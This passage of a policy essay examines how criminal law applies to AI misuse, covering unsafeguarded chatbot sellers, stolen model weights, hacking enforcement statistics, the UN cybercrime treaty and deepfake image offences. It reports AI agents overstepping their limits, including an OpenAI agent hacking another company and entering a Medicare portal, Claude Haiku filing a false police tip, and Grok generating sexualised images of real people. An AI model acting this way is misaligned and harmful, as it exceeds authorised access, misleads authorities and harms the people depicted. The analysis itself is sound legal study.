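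AI agents could make warning banners worth testing again. Older scripts ignore legal warnings, but an agent built on a language model can read them and may have been trained to respect them, so it might stop unless its operator had told it to ignore such messages. A warning would also help a prosecutor, because an operator who later read it in the agent's log could no longer claim not to have known that the access was unauthorised.

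### Sellers of AI misuse tools

Suppose a website charges $20 a month for a chatbot without safeguards, which customers use to write malicious software and fraudulent letters. The business is much like a booter, with low prices, unskilled customers and a claim to serve some lawful purpose. Existing laws against fraud and hacking tools could often apply to the seller. If the site behaved like the booters seized in December 2022, it would have an even chance of coming back, probably within a day or two, and its customers would soon find a competitor.

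Police would also find it hard to tell whether their operation had worked. The decoy servers record each attack, so attacks can be counted weekly. No comparable count of AI misuse exists, because a fraudulent letter looks the same whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. A legislature that wants to know whether a new offence reduces harm would have to fund measurement before the offence takes effect.

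Companies that supply the sellers may be better targets than the sellers. Some booters bought their attacks wholesale from others, and after the seizures Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers had provided 97 per cent of this trade. Many AI misuse tools could likewise depend on a few underlying models. If a commercial developer owns the model, it can close the seller's account in minutes, without a warrant. PayPal took similar action against booters. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, a large booter, which found that only 11 per cent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin afterwards, though vDOS probably stayed profitable. Closing accounts does not work when the seller runs a freely downloadable model on rented computers, and then the company that rents them out is the one to approach.

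Developers can also target warnings more precisely than police can. A chatbot that refuses to help a teenager attack a school's website could add that such attacks are a crime, while the teenager is still considering one. The mixed results from the adverts suggest that these warnings may have a modest effect, mainly on curious beginners who don't know the law, since professional fraudsters already do.

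### Hosts of stolen models

Takedowns are less useful against a stolen AI model than against a booter. A booter's service stops when its site goes offline, but if a thief published a frontier developer's weights and police removed them a day later, copies made that day would still work. A leading model needs expensive chips to run, which limits the number of people who could use a copy, but a hostile government or a well-funded gang could afford the chips.

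A temporary fall of 30 per cent is also worth less here than for booters. As with a ban on superintelligence, one remaining case could cause a disaster, for example if someone used a copy to make a pathogen.

The HackForums case suggests that a new offence could help against hosts that refuse to cooperate. The forum's owner was identifiable and had a business to protect, and one conversation was enough to secure cooperation. A reputable company that hosts AI models would probably also remove a stolen one on request, with or without a new law. If a host refused, an offence of knowingly keeping a stolen model online after official notice would give the police a credible threat, and the notice would prove that the host knew the model was stolen. Such an offence could work without many convictions, provided that police could find the host quickly and that the host was in a place where they could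 act.

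## Enforcement records and crimes that cross borders

Every criminal law on AI, including the proposed offence of hosting stolen models, depends on police being able to find and arrest the offender. Records of ordinary computer crime give some idea of how often they do.

### From incident to conviction

England and Wales have good figures for how much computer crime occurs, because a large household survey asks people about it whether or not they told the police. *Computer misuse incidents fall 21% in latest crime survey data* reports an official estimate of about 686,000 incidents in the year to September 2025. Prosecution and sentencing mostly fall under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the UK's main hacking law. In 2019 victims reported 17,600 cases of hacking, and 57 led to prosecution, according to ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*. For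 2018, The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) found that nearly 90 per cent of prosecutions ended in conviction and put the chance of prison at 16 per cent.

| Stage | Number | Share of estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents estimated from the survey (year to September 2025) | 686,000 | 100% |
| Reported cases (2019) | 17,600 | 2.6% |
| Prosecutions (2019) | 57 | 0.008% |
| Convictions, at 90% of prosecutions | about 51 | 0.007% |
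| Prison sentences, at 16% of convictions | about 8 | 0.001% |

The table combines figures from different years, so it gives only an order of magnitude. But prosecutions would need to have risen 120-fold since 2019 to reach even 1 per cent of incidents. On these figures, about one incident in 84,000 leads to imprisonment. In Becker's formula, a ten-year sentence with that probability is an expected punishment of about one hour in prison.

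Most cases never reach court. About one incident in 39 is reported to the police, and one report in 309 leads to charges. Courts already convict nine defendants in ten, so an offence that was easier to prove could increase convictions in cases that now go to trial by at most about a ninth. It could do more if prosecutors were rejecting cases because the present law is too narrow, but ITPro's source, the law firm RPC, blamed a lack of police resources.

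American figures cover complaints and losses, so nobody can work out from them how many offenders the courts punished. HSToday reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17 per cent from 859,532 in 2024. About 2 per cent of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

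British officials do not follow cases from start to finish either. In December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many people had been tried and convicted of cybercrime from 2022 to 2024. The minister gave no number, replying that no offence in legislation is defined as "cyber crime" and pointing to the general criminal statistics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). A separate offence of AI-assisted hacking would at least have its own count of prosecutions, which is a small point in favour of creating one.

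### What the ratios leave out

A ratio of convictions to incidents exaggerates how safe an individual hacker is from prosecution. About 571,000 of the 686,000 incidents involved unauthorised access to personal information, and a single break-in at a company can expose thousands of customers. If each hacker caused 1,000 incidents a year, 686 people would be responsible for all of them, and 57 prosecutions a year would reach 8 per cent of those people. A hacker who kept going for ten years would have a better than even chance of being prosecuted at least once. Nobody knows the number of incidents per hacker, so the risk to an offender could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

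Prosecutors also charge hackers under other laws, and a count of hacking prosecutions would miss those cases. A British hacker who steals money may face a fraud charge, which carries up to ten years in prison, whereas simple unauthorised access carries up to two. Japanese police held the teenager in the Bandai Namco case for obstruction of business.

Incidents also vary greatly in size. RPC thought the government was concentrating on large attacks that threaten national security. If so, the organisers of those attacks run a higher risk than the average suggests. Most frauds, by contrast, are small. The Office for National Statistics estimated 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. About 3 million of them involved a loss, and 70 per cent of those losses were below £250. No police force will send a request abroad over £200, but a fraudster who takes £200 from each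 of 10,000 people has made £2 million. AI tools that write personal messages in any language make that kind of fraud cheaper. Police need to connect the small cases before any of them is worth pursuing, and a new offence does not help them do that.

Crime can fall without much punishment. Computer misuse in England and Wales dropped by 61 per cent between the year to March 2017 and the year to September 2025, yet The Register counted only 422 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act in a decade. Better-protected software and more careful users probably explain more of the decline than fear of prosecution.

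### The Binance theft

Around 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The theft would count as one incident in a table, but the loss equals roughly 30 per cent of all the losses Americans reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025.

Identifying the offender, which police call attribution, is often the hardest step, because attackers work through other people's computers. Here it took about two days. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that on 31 October the FBI announced North Korea was responsible and linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor. But the announcement attributed the theft to a state and a group, while a criminal court needs a named person and proof of what that person did. Intelligence agencies are usually reluctant to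 disclose in open court how they know who was responsible.

Police also have difficulty getting evidence from other countries. Cryptocurrency thefts are unusually easy to trace, because anyone can follow the coins from address to address on a public ledger. But the records that show who controls an address may be held by an exchange in one country and a server company in another. Police normally have to make a formal request for each, which a foreign court or ministry must approve, and this can take months. In the theft described in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the thieves made thousands of apparently automated swaps within days.

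Even perfect evidence would not bring the thieves to court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with North Korea. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over attacks that included the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and in 2021 it charged him again, along with two colleagues. No court has tried any of them. Such charges still have some effect, since the accused can't travel safely and other governments can read the evidence. But they are a very weak threat of punishment for people who live in North Korea and act for its government.

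Other states shelter hackers less directly. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so American prosecutors wait for suspects to travel abroad. American agents took Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole payment card data, into custody in the Maldives in 2014, and a US court sentenced him to 27 years in 2017. He returned to Russia in August 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange. States can sometimes use such exchanges to get their hackers back before they have served their full sentences.

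Helpers who live elsewhere are easier to reach. In 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States on money laundering charges. After the Binance theft, the FBI likewise targeted the money by publishing a list of addresses and urging exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies to block transactions connected with them. An exchange that later handles coins from those addresses will struggle to claim that it did not know where they came from. Existing laws on money laundering and sanctions then apply to a company with offices, licences and directors that authorities can reach.

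AI played a part in the theft, but a new offence would not have changed that. According to Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. Adding "with the aid of AI" to the charge would not bring the defendants any closer to trial.

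### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Offenders have fewer places to avoid prosecution when more countries agree to cooperate. The measured benefits of the Budapest Convention seemed to depend on full cooperation, but China, Russia and North Korea have not joined it. In December 2024, the United Nations adopted a cybercrime treaty open to every state.

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 72 states signed the convention in Hanoi on the first day, 25 October 2025, and 96 had signed by 4 December 2026. The United States has not signed, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. At the present rate, reaching forty would take about 15 years, although states often ratify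 faster once others have done so. The UN's convention on organised crime reached forty ratifications in under three years.

The treaty requires its members to criminalise much the same acts as the Budapest Convention does, according to the list in Gulf Times' *Qatar joins the global community’s united fight against cybercrime*. It also covers several sexual offences, money laundering and extradition, and like the Budapest Convention it provides for a round-the-clock network for urgent requests. It doesn't mention AI, but it still applies to fraud committed with a chatbot.

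Countries are already limiting their commitments under the UN cybercrime convention. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register, shows that Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law, national legislation and social values. Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only where it causes serious harm. Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with members that do the same. If experience with the Budapest Convention is a guide, a government's reservations may be a fair sign of how willing it is to help.

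North Korea signed the treaty in Hanoi, but it has not ratified it and the treaty is not in force, so the signature does not oblige it to hand over anyone who robbed Binance. Ratification would change little, because a member may refuse to extradite its own citizens as long as it submits the case to its own prosecutors. That rule can work when both governments want the crime punished, but not when the government responsible for prosecuting the thief also employs him.

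The treaty is more likely to help against fraud. Cambodia and Laos, where criminal gangs run large scam operations, have signed it, as have India and Indonesia. None of the four had joined the Budapest Convention. If Britain and Cambodia both ratified the treaty and it took effect, British police could ask Cambodia to preserve a scam centre's records under an agreed procedure. If Cambodia acted on such requests, that would do more against AI-assisted fraud than heavier sentences in Britain.

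Human rights organisations, academics and technology companies object to the scope of this cooperation. Members can request electronic evidence for any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state sets its own maximum sentences. A government could make insulting the president online punishable by up to five years in prison, then ask another member for a blogger's emails. The other member may refuse if the conduct is legal there or if it believes the request punishes political opinions, but the treaty does not require it to refuse. The treaty includes a provision that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. Defenders consider this a real safeguard, while critics doubt that governments that already jail their opponents will apply it.

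The same definition would cover the superintelligence ban, whose 20-year maximum is far above the four-year threshold. In principle, a member with such a ban could ask other members for a laboratory's electronic records. The United States would have to join first, and any member where such research is legal could still refuse the request.

Negotiators may soon add offences that mention AI. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to draft a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, although the convention itself is still untested. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information with AI, and suggests liability for advertising, technical support and payment companies that "knew or should have known" criminals were using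 their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and historical content, and has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that do substantial harm.

Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other treaties leave a gap. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. This test is close to comparing a new AI offence with existing law, and AI is most likely to meet it on scale. The Chinese proposal on false information shows the danger of a vague AI offence more clearly than any domestic bill does. Once such a crime carries a four-year sentence, a country could use the cooperation clauses to request evidence from other countries for censorship cases.

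### Acts that no human intended

The enforcement problem is reversed when an AI company's own agent does the damage. Police know which company runs the agent, they can find the company, and the logs are on its servers, but no person acted with a guilty mind.

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its technology had hacked another AI company on its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Police would typically need months to establish this in a hacking case. But the claim that the technology acted on its own is also the defence, because the US hacking statute requires the offender to have acted knowingly.

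Because a company has no mind, American federal law normally attributes an employee's crime to it if the employee acted within the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This rule does not apply when no employee committed a crime, and a software agent is not legally an employee. Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" would in effect extend the rule to software. A legislature could do that explicitly by making a company criminally liable for its agent as it is for its employees. It would then have to decide what counts as the agent's knowledge, and a sentence in an agent's log about breaking its instructions would become important evidence.

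Australian law raises the same difficulty with the Medicare portal, which another OpenAI agent entered in June. The basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Extradition hardly matters here, because the company is easy to find and there is no obvious case against any individual.

The Philadelphia case involved speech. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic later reported the incident among other unintended actions on real websites, and Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026) and The Business Times covered it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

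Pennsylvania makes it a crime to give police false information, but only if the offender knows that the information is false or that he has none to give. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known that the tip existed, so the company probably committed no offence, although a person who sent the same tip could face a charge. The police complained about delay, and a duty to report such incidents within days would address that. The duty could be civil. A criminal penalty would make more sense for a company that found the tip and chose to hide it, because hiding it is intentional.

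Prosecutors and legislators have mostly turned to milder tools than criminal charges. The FBI declined to comment after the Hugging Face incident (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes the agent had written to itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

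The plaintiffs in a private lawsuit argue that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and want a court to stop those agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit without merit. The plaintiffs do not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and if they win, the court would tell the company in advance what it must prevent. Breaking that order could be contempt of court, which American judges can punish with fines or jail.

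Criminal law also supports these civil inquiries because anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation already faces up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the superintelligence bill. An executive who deleted an AI agent's logs after a federal inquiry began would have acted with intent, and an ordinary jury could understand the case.

### Criminal investigations of AI developers

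Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. It concerns Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier and had used ChatGPT beforehand. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), the state alleges that the chatbot gave tactical advice on weapons, timing and location. Uthmeier's office later extended the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after it learned that the main suspect there had also used ChatGPT.

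Under a long-standing legal theory, anyone in Florida who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. But juries must also find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen, and it is very hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. The state's subpoenas asked for the company's policies on users' threats and on cooperation with police, and for charts of its managers on three dates. Those documents could show who knew what about dangerous conversations in general, but they are unlikely to show that anyone wanted this crime, so a conviction on the existing theory looks improbable.

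Uthmeier argued that the questions should have prompted a warning to the police, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Florida could create a different kind of offence, failure to warn, and define when the duty applies, much as many states require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the bill he announced in September would instead make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes a product that takes part in a crime. Lawmakers will not consider it before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session. Whatever they pass could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

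The criminal inquiry had produced no charges by September, five months after it began, and was still open. Meanwhile, the state sued OpenAI under its law on unfair trade practices, and on 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). If the judge agreed, a civil case would have stopped AI development before any criminal law in the country did.

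France has gone further with a case involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. French police and Europol searched the Paris office of X, his social network, on 3 February 2026. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), the alleged offences include Grok's sexualised fake images of women and children and its posts denying the Holocaust. Musk did not answer a summons for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage at which French judges name a suspect. If they failed to appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

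At the end of August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for that step (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). The French have several advantages over the agents chasing North Korean thieves, including a known suspect, a local office to search and a friendly foreign government to work with. Extradition would still be difficult for at least some of the charges. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States, so the dual criminality rule would probably block extradition on that charge.

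France can try an absent defendant, however, and a conviction could lead to a warrant that police across the European Union would have to act on. Such a warrant would be a more practical threat to a businessman with a car factory near Berlin than to a programmer in Pyongyang.

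## The record of offences against AI-made sexual images

French prosecutors are pursuing Grok partly because it made sexualised fake images of women and children. Criminal laws against such images are among the first that legislators wrote with AI in mind, and some have been in force long enough for police, courts and researchers to leave a record.

### What four countries punish

A "nudify" program turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In October 2023, classmates of two American high school students used such programs on pictures the two had posted online. The outrage led Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act (Miers, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, 2025). The criminal part of the Act took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the other part gave websites until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images at a victim's request (Congressional Research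 Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether it is a real photograph or a "digital forgery" made with AI or other software. For a forgery of an adult, the prosecutor must prove that the person shown did not consent and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The offence does not apply if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person shown had voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting. For images of minors, the prosecutor must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to gratify someone's sexual desire. Making a fake and keeping it to oneself is not an offence under the Act.

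Other countries punish different steps.

| Country | Act punished | Maximum prison term | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Publishing a real or fake intimate image | 2 years; 3 if it shows a minor | May 2025 |
| United States | Threatening to publish a fake | 18 months; 30 months if it shows a minor | May 2025 |
| South Korea | Making or sharing a sexual fake | 7 years | October 2024 (a narrower version since June 2020) |
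| South Korea | Possessing, buying or viewing one | 3 years | October 2024 |
| England and Wales | Sharing a real or fake intimate image | 6 months; 2 years with intent to distress or for sexual gratification | January 2024 |
| England and Wales | Making a fake of an adult, or asking for one | 6 months | February 2026 |
| Italy | Distributing AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices that could pass as genuine and cause unjust harm | 5 years | October 2025 |

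South Korea's offence originally punished making a fake only if the maker meant to distribute it, so a suspect could claim the images were for private use. Parliament removed that condition in September 2024, after reports that Telegram groups were trading fakes of students, teachers and soldiers. Italy's offence covers more than sexual material, but it may not cover fakes that their makers label as fake, even though these can humiliate the victim just as much.

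Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, separates "malicious" interactions with AI, in which somebody means to do harm, from "dangerous" ones, in which a lawful use goes wrong. Sexual fakes are mostly malicious, so criminal intent is seldom hard to establish. Legislators have to decide whether to punish making a fake, sharing it or supplying the tool. European Union law generally criminalises content only when it is distributed, with child abuse material the main exception. Some scholars whom Panattoni cites think that an offence of merely making a deepfake would have little practical use, because police learn of the image only when someone publishes it.

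That argument does not always hold. Police sometimes find unpublished images when they search a phone for other reasons, and South Korea's possession offence lets them bring charges.

### Arrests and sentences

South Korea has the largest record. Its National Police Agency counted 156 reports of sexual deepfakes in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. The offence had been in force since 2020, so it didn't prevent the rise. However, much of the increase followed the publicity about the Telegram groups, and a rise in reports can reflect victims' greater trust in the police as well as more fakes.

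Police arrested 682 suspects in 2024, or about 57 for every 100 reports. In Britain, one hacking report in 309 led to a prosecution. Arrests are not prosecutions, but the difference is still very large. Victims of sexual fakes often know the person responsible, who may be a classmate. Sentences can be heavy. A Seoul court gave ten years to the main offender in a case involving graduates of Seoul National University, and an appeal court reduced the term to nine.

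The United States has far fewer cases. Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, found that three people had been charged under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by July 2026, 14 months after it became law. The first to be convicted was James Strahler of Ohio, who had harassed at least six women with threats and AI-made images. Police questioned him two days after one of the women reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. A court ordered him to stay away from her, but three months later he was sending images to her co-workers.

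A court sentenced Strahler to 15 years on 8 September 2026, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). Beck lists one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one concerning child abuse images. Only the forgery count falls under the new Act, and it could add two years at most, so at least 13 of the 15 years rest on older offences. Because criminal laws cannot apply retroactively, that count must concern images he published after the Act was signed, so neither the new law nor his earlier arrest had stopped him.

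The other two cases better show what the Act adds. The Department of Justice accuses two men of posting thousands of fake sexual images, mostly of actresses, singers and politicians, and one of them of posting hundreds that show people who are not public figures. Beck reports that one man's page had at least 2.1 million visits. Neither man is accused of stalking or extorting anybody, so they might well have faced no federal charge without the Act. Several states already had their own offences, but a federal one avoids arguments about which state may prosecute.

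American prosecutors did not need a new offence for AI-made sexual images of real children. *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (Croft, 2026) reports that a Georgia court gave a former school vendor 40 years on 118 counts of sexual exploitation for AI-made images of more than 150 victims. The Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) reports a 60-month sentence for possessing altered images. But Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects having AI-made sexual images of children at home if no real child appears in them. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing the images. An American version of South Korea's possession offence would probably meet a similar First Amendment objection.

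Britain's offence of sharing sexual images covers both photographs and fakes, so the number of charges doesn't show how many involved AI. The British offence of making a fake is less than a year old, and Italy's offence is only slightly older.

### Whether the fakes became rarer

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide the best before-and-after evidence in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They counted weekly posts on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it.

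To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake category, a weighted mix of the same forum's ordinary pornography categories chosen to follow the deepfake category closely before the vote. If the mix predicts 1,000 posts in a later week and the deepfake category receives 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts. They then ran the same calculation on every ordinary category to see whether gaps that large also appeared where no law had changed.

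| Forum and category | Extra posts a week after the vote | Larger than in every ordinary category? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | +737 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Yes, but with only nine categories to compare |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan board and found that 86 per cent asked for AI-made sexual images of someone, often a girlfriend, classmate or colleague. They conclude that the two events moved activity between sites without suppressing it.

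Displacement from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the rise. That site received roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Better image generators are another likely cause, and their effect would not show up in the ordinary categories. Activity on Website A had also begun to climb in March, as a British deadline for online safety checks approached. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can cover pictures of people who do not exist, and the number of posts under the "fakes" label, which matches the crime more closely, hardly changed.

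So the study found no sign that the law reduced sexual fakes, but it cannot show that the law increased them. It also tested the law before it had taken full effect. By the end of September 2025, no court had convicted anyone under the Act, and the removal duty was still eight months away. The Cambridge research on booters likewise found that a criminal law had little effect before police enforced it.

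### The duty to remove images

Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and opened a website for complaints the day it took effect (FTC, 2026). Its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, according to The Record. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, so a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million.

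There is some reason to expect this to work. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an audit, done before the duty applied, in which researchers reported fake nudes to X through two channels. Reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on a notice, so the audit suggests that X could remove images quickly when it had a legal reason to.

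No comparable measurement covers the months since May 2026. Repeating the forum study around that date could separate the effects of the Act's two parts, because the crime was already in force and only the removal duty was new. On enforcement, CyberScoop reports that experts question the FTC's resources and priorities, and Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) describes a fear that platforms will handle requests inconsistently and leave too many posts up. The removal rules also mention only "intimate visual depictions", whereas the criminal part names digital forgeries separately. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read this as leaving AI fakes out of the removal duty, though the Act's definitions suggest they are included.

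Critics of the Act worry more that platforms will remove lawful images. Miers accepts that sexual fakes do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Platforms have an incentive to remove too much, because they risk a fine if they wrongly leave an image up but are immune from claims if they wrongly remove a lawful one in good faith. A politician could use a notice against an embarrassing news photograph, and the platform would have two days to decide. The advocacy group ARI, which supports the law, replies in its *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the law is narrowly tailored and that the speech at stake has little if any expressive value.

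That reply is convincing for the criminal offence, because a prosecutor must prove lack of consent and show that the image is not a matter of public concern. But the removal rules, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, contain no exception for public concern. Congress could reduce the danger without changing the offence, for example by penalising false notices and letting the person who posted an image contest its removal.

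### Grok as a test case

In late 2025 xAI let users of its social network, X, ask Grok to edit pictures. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including minors, within weeks. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026.

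Between 19 February and 27 March, after the restrictions, Fontana and colleagues sampled about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of these, or 3 per cent, Grok had supplied a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. Such cases appeared throughout the five weeks. The study cannot show how much the restrictions helped, because nobody had taken the same measurement before January. But neither the restrictions nor the federal offence, which had been in force for nine months, ended the practice.

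Much of this may not have been a crime under the Act. The federal definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, but 54 per cent of the cases involved a change to a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit or bikini. It is also unclear who "publishes" the picture, since the user types the request but the image appears on Grok's account. A prosecutor could argue that the user published it through Grok, while a defendant could argue that xAI did.

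The Grok cases also weaken the objection that police cannot detect the making of a fake. Fontana and colleagues point out that on X, making, targeting and publishing happen in a single public act. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Police or X could have identified these people easily. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after reports from X.

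The British Parliament passed an offence of making fakes in June 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026, after the scandal. For those eight months the offence was symbolic because nobody could be charged with it.

The user offences do not cover the company's own conduct, and Panattoni is cautious about extending criminal liability to it. Offering a general image editor is lawful, and an operator that merely makes it available shares little of a user's guilt. Panattoni would explore criminal liability for the company if it intentionally or recklessly ignored a required standard of care and serious harm followed. No such standard is settled yet. The argument against xAI is stronger for the period after January, when it knew what users were doing, and would be stronger still if the law clearly required it to block such edits. The European Commission has opened a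 formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which provides for fines but not prison. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user.

### Action against tools and sites

Blocking one chatbot helps only if offenders lack good substitutes. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used more than 100 web-based models, according to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 that they examined closely, 96 per cent targeted women. Once someone has downloaded such a model, no company can monitor its use.

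Governments have nevertheless begun to act against suppliers. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC warned 12 nudify websites to comply with the removal duty. Beck adds that San Francisco's city attorney demanded in July that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Removing the apps may reduce casual use, because a teenager who can't find one in the store may give up, even if it doesn't stop a determined harasser.

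In June 2026 American authorities seized two sites that published deepfake nudes of famous women, after a tip from Italy (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them. Such cooperation is easier when each country punishes the conduct, which is a real benefit of having the offences. But experience with booters (DDoS-for-hire services) gives little confidence that users of the seized sites stopped.

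### Teenagers as offenders

South Korean police arrested 682 people for such offences in 2024. Of these, 548 were teenagers, including 104 under 14, who are too young for criminal punishment there. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child safety organisation Thorn, one in eight knew a victim, according to the Daily Citizen, the news service of a Christian advocacy group.

A law that legislators wrote with predators in mind therefore falls largely on schoolchildren. Critics fear that it will give a 15-year-old a criminal record, and possibly a place on a sex offender register, for an act that took a minute. Some victims may also stay silent if speaking up could send a classmate to prison.

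Supporters answer that the victims are usually children too, that the images can follow them for years, and that schools may treat the matter as a prank if no law forbids it. They can also point to juvenile courts, which may order counselling or supervision. British police can already record that a child shared a sexual image without seeking a charge. These replies justify having an offence, but not a long maximum sentence for minors, since the evidence on deterrence suggests teenagers pay little attention to maximum sentences. They may pay more attention to a teacher who tells them that making such images is a crime and that police usually find out who did it.

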